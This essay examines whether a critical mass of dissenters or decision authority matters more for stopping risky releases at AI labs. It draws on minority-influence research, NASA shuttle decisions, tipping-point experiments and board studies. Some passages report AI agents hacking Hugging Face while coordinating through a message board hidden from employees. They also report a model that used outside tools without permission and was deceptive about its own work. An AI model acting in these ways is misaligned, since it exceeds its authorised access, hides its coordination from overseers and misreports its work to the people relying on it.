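Other researchers have found some value in appointing a devil's advocate. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, a devil's advocate helped stop groups from seeking only information that suited them, though real disagreement helped more. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that kept putting money into a losing option. The tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An official reviewer may therefore help most where some people already have doubts.

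*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) provides the best experimental case that one dissenter is enough. In the study, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member's own information favoured a weaker candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups that agreed from the start hardly ever identified the best candidate. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when no member initially favoured the best candidate, and one dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. The improvement came mainly from more intensive discussion.

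That last result is less settled than the others. In an earlier experiment by the same team, groups with one dissenter chose correctly 5% of the time and groups split three ways did so 50% of the time, but the split groups always included someone who favoured the right answer.

When a lab decides whether to release a model, the relevant facts are often split among several people. A tester knows that the filter fails on certain requests, a security engineer knows that the logs would miss those failures, and a manager knows that a big customer plans to switch the filter off. Each fact alone may look tolerable. A single objection, even a mistaken one, could keep the meeting going for another hour and bring all three facts together.

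### From small groups to a company

In all these experiments, the "few" were a large share of the group. Asch's subject and his partner made up about a quarter of theirs, Moscovici's pair were a third, and Nemeth's lone dissenter was one of four. In Kanter's terms, these groups were tilted rather than skewed. The results therefore fit the claim that one or two people are enough and the claim that a quarter of the group is enough equally well. A team of 20 would need two dissenters under the first claim and five under the second. Later experiments with committed minorities in larger groups can better distinguish between the two.

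Participants also had nothing to lose by calling a slide green, whereas an executive who accepts a safety objection may lose weeks of revenue. Even so, the experiment doesn't necessarily overstate minority influence. Experts may honestly disagree about whether a filter will hold, which leaves more room for argument than the color of a slide that anyone can see is blue.

A line-judging experiment that Butera and colleagues describe is less comforting. When Mugny told subjects that the task involved optical illusions, so that one side was probably just mistaken, the minority lost all its influence and people believed the majority. In a dispute over whether a filter will hold, one side is also mistaken, so a lone tester needs a demonstration more than she needs consistency. If she gets past the filter in front of the team, it hardly matters how many people agreed with her beforehand.

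Private conversion may also never affect a decision. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, complains that researchers set out to explain social change but ended up mostly measuring individual attitudes. In Moscovici's original theory, individual conversion leads to social change when converts cautiously tell each other that they have changed their minds. Once a significant number have said so in public, the group has a new norm. So even the leading theory of small minorities relies on something like a critical mass at the end. This process also takes time, which a dissenter may not have if a release is days away.

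Prislin offers one reason for more optimism. Most experiments tested people who read or heard a minority's view and then answered alone. When groups had to discuss a question and agree on an answer, researchers have often seen members openly move towards the minority. A release meeting is much more like these group discussions, provided that the dissenter is in the room.

### People who start things

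The political scientists Childs and Krook (2009), in *Analysing Women's Substantive Representation*, propose that researchers look for "critical actors" instead of asking how many women a parliament needs. These are legislators, male or female, who start proposals for women or embolden others to do so, however many women hold seats. In Granovetter's terms they have low thresholds, since they may hold the same opinions as their colleagues but will act on them first.

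Childs and Krook's clearest example is Christine McCafferty, a Labour member of the British parliament who campaigned for three years to cut the tax on sanitary products. She put forward three motions that other members could sign like petitions, and by the third, 84% of Labour's women and 73% of its men had signed. An adviser to Gordon Brown, the chancellor, heard her on the radio and spoke to him about it. A Treasury minister who already favoured the cut worked out the details, and the government made the cut in 2000. Childs and Krook think it highly unlikely that anything would have happened without her.

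They are probably right, but that doesn't mean she was enough on her own. By the end, she had most of her party's signatures and a sympathetic minister. The example supports a more modest claim, that numbers and authority may have no effect until one person makes use of them.

A group can play the same part, at some risk to its members. In 1976, 18 of the 36 women among Sweden's Social Democratic members of parliament defied their leaders with a motion to reserve a month of parental leave for fathers. Parliament rejected the motion, but the party put the idea into its programme that autumn. Senior figures tried and failed to remove two of the women from their seats.

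Critical actors are much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Childs and Krook accept that such people can fail and that their failures leave less evidence. Anyone who studies only successful campaigns will find a determined person behind each one, but won't learn how often determined people fail.

A critical actor in an AI company does not have to work on safety. She could be a product manager who asks at every launch meeting whether anyone has answered the testers, until people begin to prepare an answer.

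### A dozen people in a lab

Some writers apply the same argument directly to AI companies. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, argues that a small number of committed employees can influence how a lab develops its models, because building anything new takes many people and technical staff make many choices about what to test and which problems to fix first. The essay also relies on how hard such staff are to replace, which is a separate source of power.

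The essay is more convincing about these everyday choices than about the big ones. It concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because the leaders control the budgets. In its most dramatic example, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated after threatening to leave en masse.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines a careless company where only ten employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI. He argues that ten could do far more good than none, though several commenters doubted that they would have much influence.

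A similar disagreement arose on an AI safety forum over whether lab employees who want a worldwide halt to building more powerful AI should say so openly. One participant thought that if even twelve respected people at one lab did, their colleagues would find the opinion easier to voice. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that a handful of staff would matter when famous scientists had already said such things and the heads of the labs had not. He preferred internal memos and discussion because he feared that public statements would lead senior figures to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. A third participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, had once agreed with him but no longer did. In his experience, very few people acted on their own beliefs and nearly everyone watched everyone else, so a few who spoke honestly could have a large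 effect.

Whether twelve open dissenters are enough depends largely on what the silent majority thinks. If many employees privately agree with them, the twelve could make it easier for those employees to speak up, as a single ally did for the subject in Asch's conformity experiments. If most employees disagree, the twelve are closer to the pair of dissenters in Moscovici's experiment, who changed about 8% of the majority's answers.

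Whether a few people are enough also depends on who comes across them. In a lab of 5,000 people who work in teams of 20, twelve dissenters would sit on at most 12 of the 250 teams, so more than 95% of teams would have none. It matters that the twelve are respected, because colleagues who never meet them would have to read what they write and care what they think. The DeepMind researcher's approach of persuading particular senior people may need even fewer allies, but it depends on reaching someone who can change the decision.

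## The case that decision authority matters most

A safety researcher whose signature is required to release a model can stop the release by not signing, even if she has no allies or reputation. People who think decision authority matters most accept that dissenters are often few and timid, but they see this as the smaller problem. Before asking how many employees object to a release, they ask who has to approve it, what happens if an approver refuses, and whether the approvers are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

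On this view, dissenters still have to convince whoever holds the veto that there is reason to worry, but that may be only one person. An engineer can spend a week preparing a demonstration for a single vice president, and 200 signatures may not help her if the number of signatures doesn't sway him.

### The same minority under two rules

Suppose again that 5% of a lab's employees think the next release is unsafe, and that eight employees drawn by lottery decide whether it goes ahead. If a share p of the staff would object, the chance that at least k of the n people in the room object is

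P = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

If the release needs a majority, it takes four objectors to block it, and the chance of drawing at least four is about 0.04%. If it needs everyone's consent, one objector is enough, and the chance of drawing at least one is about 34%. To have that chance under majority rule, the proportion of worried staff would have to rise from 5% to about 37%, so changing the rule helps dissenters as much as a sevenfold increase in their number.

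Requiring unanimity would also block many safe releases. If each of the eight members had a 5% chance of objecting by mistake, the group would block 34% of them. A company that blocked a third of its safe releases would soon change the rule or choose members who never objected.

The calculation also assumes that people say what they think regardless of the decision rule. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether the rule affects who speaks. They formed 94 groups of five and randomly assigned each group's number of women, from zero to five, and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously. Each group discussed how to redistribute money between higher and lower earners. The researchers measured how long each person talked and afterwards asked the members who had been most influential.

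Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. In groups that decided by majority, the gap disappeared only when there were many women, as the research on tokenism would suggest. It also disappeared when a few women were in a group that had to be unanimous, even when there was only one woman among four men.

In groups that had to decide unanimously, adding more women did not help women further. Once men were the minority, they benefited from the unanimity rule and took more than their share of the conversation. Unanimity seems to help whoever is outnumbered, probably because the others cannot finish without them. If so, dissenters need critical mass where the larger side can outvote them, and need it much less where it can't.

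The women in this experiment were a minority by sex, not by opinion, so the result may not carry over to dissenters. *Inside the Jury* (1983), by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, describes a study closer to their case. 69 mock juries watched a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial, and some needed all 12 votes for a verdict while others needed ten or eight. People in small factions participated more when the verdict had to be unanimous. Juries that could decide by majority tended to vote sooner, and their larger factions argued more forcefully, since they didn't need to win over the last few holdouts.

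But being heard did little to change the result. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 45 years of research and found that the decision rule had little effect on which verdict juries reached, although juries required to be unanimous failed to agree more often. For a dissenter in a lab, a deadlock could be as good as a victory if the model stays unreleased until everyone consents, but it is a defeat if the launch goes ahead as planned unless the group agrees to stop it.

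Jurors and experimental subjects also go home afterwards, whereas a safety researcher who holds up a launch has to work the next day with colleagues who all know who did it. Most of Asch's subjects gave in to the majority at least once when judging the length of a line, even though nothing was at stake. A veto may therefore be worth little if its holder can't bear to use it alone.

### How Thiokol gave up its veto

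The Challenger disaster is the best-known case of engineers who correctly warned of a danger and were overruled. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal properly. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. The temperature was forecast to fall well below freezing that night.

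Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, attacked the recommendation in a conference call. One of them, George Hardy, said it appalled him but that he would not launch against the advice of the contractor, Thiokol, which therefore had something close to a veto.

Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch, without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it instead. Challenger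 broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

More objectors would probably not have changed much. The managers already knew what their engineers thought, and an eleventh or twelfth engineer, like Boisjoly, would have had no vote. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They could not prove it was unsafe, because nobody had flown in such cold.

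The people who held the veto had a strong reason not to use it. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. An AI company's equivalent might be a head of safety who has the right to stop a release but reports to the executive who promised it to investors.

According to the Rogers Commission's report, the people with the final say over the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. If that is right, one phone call to one of them might have done more to prevent the launch than a petition by every engineer at Thiokol.

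In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's normal procedures, and that engineers themselves had accepted O-ring damage on earlier flights as tolerable. The charts the engineers presented the night before the launch also did not clearly show the link between cold and damage. On her account, giving Boisjoly a vote would have helped that night, but it would not have corrected years of shared judgement that the joints were good enough.

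### An independent authority after Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost another shuttle in a similar way. A piece of foam insulation struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras, but the mission's managers did not try to get them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its 2003 report that engineers once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe.

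The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A shuttle manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would therefore need consent from someone with no stake in launching on time.

NASA changed the design over the next few years but kept the central idea. Its senior engineering, safety and medical officials now form a chain of command separate from the one that runs its programmes. A formal dissent goes up both chains, if necessary to the head of the agency. In some circumstances a manager can still proceed during the appeal, as long as the next level up knows about it. That exception would be dangerous in an AI lab, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

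The new arrangement soon faced a test. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them but overruled them. He reasoned that foam might damage the shuttle but was unlikely to kill the crew, who could shelter in the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections and did not try to stop the flight. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

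Unlike in the Challenger case, the person who made the decision knew that Scolese and O'Connor disagreed, and why, but didn't act on their advice. The safe landing doesn't prove them wrong, since a launch with a one in fifty chance of disaster would usually end well. But the case shows the limits of NASA's reform, because an independent official can force a disagreement upwards and somebody at the top can still overrule it.

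### Who can stop a release at a lab

The three largest Western labs have each published a framework for dangerous capabilities that describes who reviews a model and who approves it. The table is based on the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Lab | Who only advises | Who decides | Who stands above them |
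|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and review the results | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of whose members an outside trust may choose |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the case that the model is safe | An "appropriate" governance body, such as one of several internal safety councils | Not specified |

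OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. An employee who convinces the whole group has therefore been heard by senior people but may still not change the decision.

OpenAI's board committee has the stronger right. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, reported in September 2024 that the company had given it authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general later made the power to halt releases one of her terms for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and doesn't run a product or a sales team. That makes him similar to the independent authority the Columbia investigators had in mind, though he is much further removed from the company's work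 than a NASA engineer is from a shuttle.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is much closer to the work than an outside director, but much less independent. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, may care about safety more than any outside director would, but as a co-founder he also has a strong interest in the company's success. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change the board over time, but too slowly to have much influence on a launch planned for next week.

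Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest for a dissenter to use. If she doesn't know which council will review a model, she can't tell whom to persuade. She can presumably find out inside the company, but an outsider can't check whether the council had a real choice.

Authority over training is less clear than authority over release. In its older policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. *Time* reported that the company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. A rule that a company can rewrite protects dissenters less than a law does, although changing it in public at least causes the company some embarrassment.

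Labs can stop training when they want to. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Earlier that month, OpenAI had paused some internal work on its upcoming Astra model for a different reason. It told Axios it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and the work did not meet its stricter security requirements.

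Written rules mattered in that second case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so nobody needed to collect signatures to get them. But the rule didn't forbid a release. On 3 September the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with more protection against harmful hacking, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The framework would not have supported an employee who thought no model with such abilities should be released.

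### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's annual developer conference, an obvious place to announce a new model, was the next day.

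The new model was supposed to handle long tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it went beyond what people had asked it to do, including by using outside tools and services without seeking permission, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar's (2026) summary of the Journal's reporting.

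These problems are worse together. A user can undo an unwanted action if the model reports it. If an agent cancels the wrong subscription and then describes the job as finished, the user may not find out until the service stops working.

According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Journal, saying the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the article did not identify. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after a launch. That matters because cancelling a release does not by itself stop employees from using the model.

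*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. A model has to stay within its task, but it also shouldn't give up at the first obstacle. Someone has to set the bar by deciding how much overreach is acceptable in return for persistence, and two careful people could disagree about it.

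OpenAI's published framework may not have required the cancellation. The 2025 version set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, but none for a model that misreports its own work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards even though it had crossed the hacking threshold. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Filters can block many harmful requests from users, but they do little to stop a model from lying about what it did.

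It isn't clear who made the decision. Neither Gangwar nor Kanchwala names a person, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company. Jain was the public face of the decision, but she may not have had the final say. Under the 2025 framework, the decision would have belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated, unless the board's committee stepped in. Altman may have had little to do with it, because according to eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*, he had by then handed off oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising money and building data centres.

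On the available evidence, this was most likely OpenAI's ordinary process producing an unusual result, rather than dissent. Gangwar writes that the company's researchers raised concerns during testing, which could describe either a quarrel or a routine report. It would count as dissent only if somebody objected to a release that the company still meant to make after seeing the results. The October date shows that OpenAI had intended to release the model, but not that anyone defended the plan once the tests came back. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) relays the company's own explanation, that internal testing had shown the model fell short of its safety standards.

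This case still supports the view that decision authority matters most. The lab stopped the release, apparently because the model's testers found a problem and someone with the power to cancel took it seriously. There was no known petition or threat to resign over the release, though an unrecorded argument may have come first. A lab that works this way depends less on staff taking personal risks to object.

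Outside pressure makes it harder to tell what caused the cancellation, which came after months of trouble with OpenAI's agents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Kobie lists intrusions into an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. The week before the cancellation, according to Kanchwala, OpenAI had said it would pause training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools. Anthropic's leaders had called for the industry to slow down, Altman had backed them, and employees had issued their own statement in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Another rogue agent would have been very expensive that autumn, so an executive with little sympathy for the safety team might have made the same choice.

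A better test of authority would be a case in which a model failed the same evaluations when a competitor was about to launch and there was no scandal in the news.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had more authority than almost any safety dissenter could hope for. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its directors did not answer to investors or staff. On 17 November, four of the six directors, including the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive and from the board, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

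The directors who fired Altman could not make the decision last. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. The Verge attributes Altman's return to pressure from staff and Microsoft.

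The reversal of Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI in 2023 is the strongest evidence against the view that authority matters most. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and nobody seriously disputed it. But that right was of little use if the staff left for Microsoft, so the directors' power depended on several hundred employees being willing to work under someone else.

The case doesn't straightforwardly support the critical-mass view, because the employees organised against the body responsible for restraining the company. They also felt less strongly than their numbers suggest. Business Insider later reported that some had felt pressure to sign. Granovetter's model explains how that could happen, since someone who would never have been among the first ten signatories may find it very awkward to be one of the last 30 holdouts. Employees also had money at stake, as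 many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave more credible and less risky.

It is also debatable whether the firing was a safety decision. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed it for OpenAI's new board, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even if no particular model prompted the decision, on her account the directors could not oversee safety because they could not trust what they heard.

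Toner also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. If so, the directors were in much the same position as the NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch without knowing engineers had objected. Directors can't use their authority to stop a release they don't know about. An employee with concerns could have told them, but only if she knew they wanted to hear from her and she had a safe way to reach them.

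The directors weakened their position by giving staff no detailed evidence against Altman, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't judge. A few respected researchers willing to defend the decision in public might have divided the staff, but Sutskever, the most prominent candidate, changed sides within three days.

Defenders of authority can reasonably reply that removing a chief executive is unusually hard to sustain, because hundreds of people have to keep working for a new leader. Blocking one release is easier to sustain because staff only have to hold back a product, and few engineers would give up their shares over a three-week delay. The power that OpenAI's board committee now has to halt a launch may therefore be more useful in practice than the old board's power to fire Altman, even though it looks weaker. But if the committee repeatedly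 blocked major releases against the wishes of the chief executive and most of the staff, its members would eventually need the kind of support that the 2023 board lacked.

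## Whether there is a threshold, and where it lies

Estimates of the critical mass range from 10% to 40% of a group, which would be 500 to 2,000 dissenters in a lab with 5,000 employees. There may also be no threshold, in which case each additional dissenter helps a little.

To test for a threshold, researchers have to compare groups just below the supposed threshold with groups just above it. If influence grows steadily, one more dissenter should make a small difference, but at a threshold one more can turn failure into success. Researchers can't add dissenters to a company one at a time, so the clearest evidence comes from games.

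### A game about names

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 194 people recruited online to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Partners earned 10 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents each if they didn't. Players learned what their partner had typed but not who the partner was. Everyone in a group was soon using the same name, although players were paid only for agreeing with their partner.

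Confederates then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept at it for the rest of the game. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, they failed, and on average only 6% of the real players were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the real players switched. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

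The jump follows from how players seem to have chosen names. Centola's team could predict about 80% of their choices by assuming that each player typed whichever name had come up most often in roughly the last 12 rounds. If 10% of a player's partners say "Mary", the chance that she hears it in at least seven of 12 rounds is about one in 20,000. If 25% say it, the chance is about one in 70. A player who switches, even briefly, says "Mary" to others, who then hear it more often, and some of them switch too. The tipping point is where converts start to recruit others faster than they drift back.

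Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, varied players' memory and preferences in simulations. The tipping point was about 24% when players remembered 12 rounds and 40% when they remembered 100. If players liked the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% was enough. A lab whose staff remember years of uneventful launches is probably closer to the long-memory case, while one that has just had a bad accident may be closer to the case where people already want something new.

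Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere, and ten groups are too few to estimate the figure precisely even for this game. The experiment is strong evidence that a jump can happen, but weaker evidence about the percentage at which it happens.

### Why another model tips at 10%

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, got a much lower figure from a computer model. Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of her opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop the other opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it to his own. Everyone starts with B except a committed few who hold A and never change.

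The model's tipping point is a committed minority of 9.8% of the population. Below that point, the time until everyone converts grows exponentially with population size, so a minority in a large company would effectively never convert everyone else. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size, and conversion is quick.

The two models differ only in the rule people use to choose an opinion. In the 10% model, a person converts after hearing the new opinion twice in a row. In the 25% model, she converts only if she hears it more often than the old one over a dozen rounds. Xie's team intended the 10% model for opinions that people can change easily. An engineer's private view of a release might change that easily, but her written recommendation to delay it probably wouldn't.

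The size of the minority needed also depends on how much its members communicate. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) simulated people who communicated at different rates. When the most active people were the committed ones, the minority could be about a tenth of the size it needed to be when its members were chosen at random. This partly reconciles critical mass with the view that a few people are enough, since 1% of the staff might have the same effect as 10% if they talk to everybody. The simulations also suggest that divisions between communities make a consensus harder to overturn, so a safety team whose members talk mostly to each other may find it harder to change the lab's views.

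Recent work treats the threshold as variable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20% to 30% as the typical range but notes that it shifts with how people think and who is connected to whom. *Indirect tipping* (2026) describes a way to measure the critical mass in groups of AI agents separately for each pair of old and new conventions. The agents start with memories that contain only the old convention. The researchers then try committed groups of different sizes, starting at 50%, until they find the tipping point to the nearest percentage point. They also test whether a committed group could first move the others to a halfway convention. Dissenters in a lab might try something similar by first asking for a rule that executives must read the test results, and later for a rule that failed tests block a release.

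### When standing out is expensive

In Centola's game, nobody had a reason to prefer one name to another. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied groups that had good reason to change and often didn't. The experiment divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, players were paired at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one, players came to earn more from green, until all of them did, and everyone knew this was happening.

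A player whose partner chose a different colour paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing that colour. The first people to try green therefore paid the most. There were no confederates, so any change had to come from players willing to lose money.

The researchers used a version of Granovetter's threshold model to predict which groups would change. The tipping threshold f is the share of players choosing green at which even someone who expects to influence nobody gains by joining them:

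f = 0.5 − 0.5 · b/p,

where b is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest possible penalty. If the gain is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30%. If it is only 14% of the penalty, the threshold is 43%. The model predicted that groups would change when the threshold was below about 35% and get stuck when it was above.

| What the researchers did | Threshold | Groups that switched to green |
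|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Raised the gain from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lowered the penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Let players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Polled players on which colour they preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Told players what most people in other groups had come to prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Made the groups smaller | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Rewarded the first to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
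| Showed players others' choices immediately | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The baseline groups stayed with blue even though every player eventually preferred green. So a group may never change, even when far more than a critical mass of its members agree, if too few of them act. A poll that changed nobody's pay got five out of six groups to move. This supports the idea that an anonymous survey could help safety dissenters as much as recruiting more of them would.

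The players who could set the penalty made things worse by raising it over time, especially after they had lost money through a mismatch themselves. Engineers who have had to rework a launch because of one colleague's objection may likewise be less patient with the next objection.

People who tolerated risk and disliked conforming were the most likely to switch early. Most early switchers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in groups where the change succeeded. Change in these groups needed a threshold low enough to reach and a few people willing to earn less to reach it.

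### Three women on a board

Boards are a closer match for a release meeting than online games are, because company directors make real decisions, with money at stake and a chief executive to answer them. Much of the case for "three or more" women on a board comes from interviews. For *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards*, Kramer, Konrad and Erkut (2006) interviewed 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and seven corporate secretaries from large American companies. Women who had served alone described colleagues who didn't listen to them or left them out of some discussions. A second woman helped because each could pick up a point the other had raised, even if she disagreed with it, and make the board deal with it properly. With three, the men stopped treating any one of them as the source of the "woman's point of view", partly because the women often disagreed with each other.

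These are recollections, and people can easily remember a gradual improvement as a turning point. Broome, Conley and Krawiec's *Does Critical Mass Matter?*, based on 46 interviews with directors and other insiders, found more limited support for the idea. *Seen and not heard*, which draws on observation of three boards with at least three women each, questions whether reaching three removes the barriers to taking part.

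Torchia, Calabrò and colleagues (2010), in *Critical Mass Theory and Women Directors' Contribution to Board Strategic Tasks*, tested whether three women form a critical mass on a board, using data from 317 Norwegian companies. Chief executives rated how far their boards took part in making long-term strategy and following it up. Boards with three or more women, about a fifth of the sample, scored higher. But the study compared them with all the other boards as a single group, whether they had no women, one or two, so a steady rise with each additional woman could have produced the same result. The ratings were also chief executives' opinions, and the study didn't measure what directors said or how the companies performed. The choice of three rested partly on the pressure that a majority of three exerted on one person in Asch's experiments, but three women on a board are usually outnumbered.

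The best evidence of a threshold comes from Schwartz-Ziv (2017), in *Gender and Board Activeness*. She obtained confidential board minutes, which recorded what each participant said, from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. For each of 1,313 items discussed at 155 meetings, she noted whether the board asked for more information or took an initiative, such as revising a proposal before approving it.

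Boards did one or the other on 9.6% of items when at most one woman was present, 11.0% when there were two, 17.0% when there were three and 13.1% when there were four or more. The rate seems to jump at three rather than climb steadily. After she adjusted for the company, the topic and several other factors, having at least three women and three men in the room raised the rate by 9.8 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 12.4%. Having at least two of each made no significant difference. She also found no effect of having one or two of each in committees, where about four members were present on average.

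Directors choose which meetings to attend, so women might have come when they expected a lively discussion. To check this, Schwartz-Ziv predicted attendance from whether directors also had a committee meeting that day. The companies paid directors by the meeting, so a second meeting gave them more reason to come, and the companies usually fixed the dates months before they set the agendas. With attendance predicted this way, the effect remained but grew to about 56 percentage points, which is hard to believe, and she considers the smaller estimate more accurate. Her study gives better grounds than the Norwegian survey for thinking that the mix of people in the room affected the discussion, though it covers only 11 companies and she coded all the minutes herself.

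The board study can't show whether the threshold is three people or about a third of the group. About eight directors attended a typical meeting, so three women made up 37% of it. Testing instead whether women made up 35% to 65% of those present gave similar results. The two thresholds are nearly the same on a board of eight, but among 5,000 employees, 35% would be 1,750 people.

A board can ask more questions and propose more initiatives without changing its mind, and studies of outcomes find weaker effects. *Women on Boards of Directors and Corporate Social Performance* (Byron and Post, 2016) pools 87 samples and finds a generally positive link between women directors and responsible company behavior. *The Relationship Between Board Diversity and Corporate Environmental Performance* pools 48 articles and finds a weak positive link. The studies of profits that Schwartz-Ziv reviews have mixed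 results.

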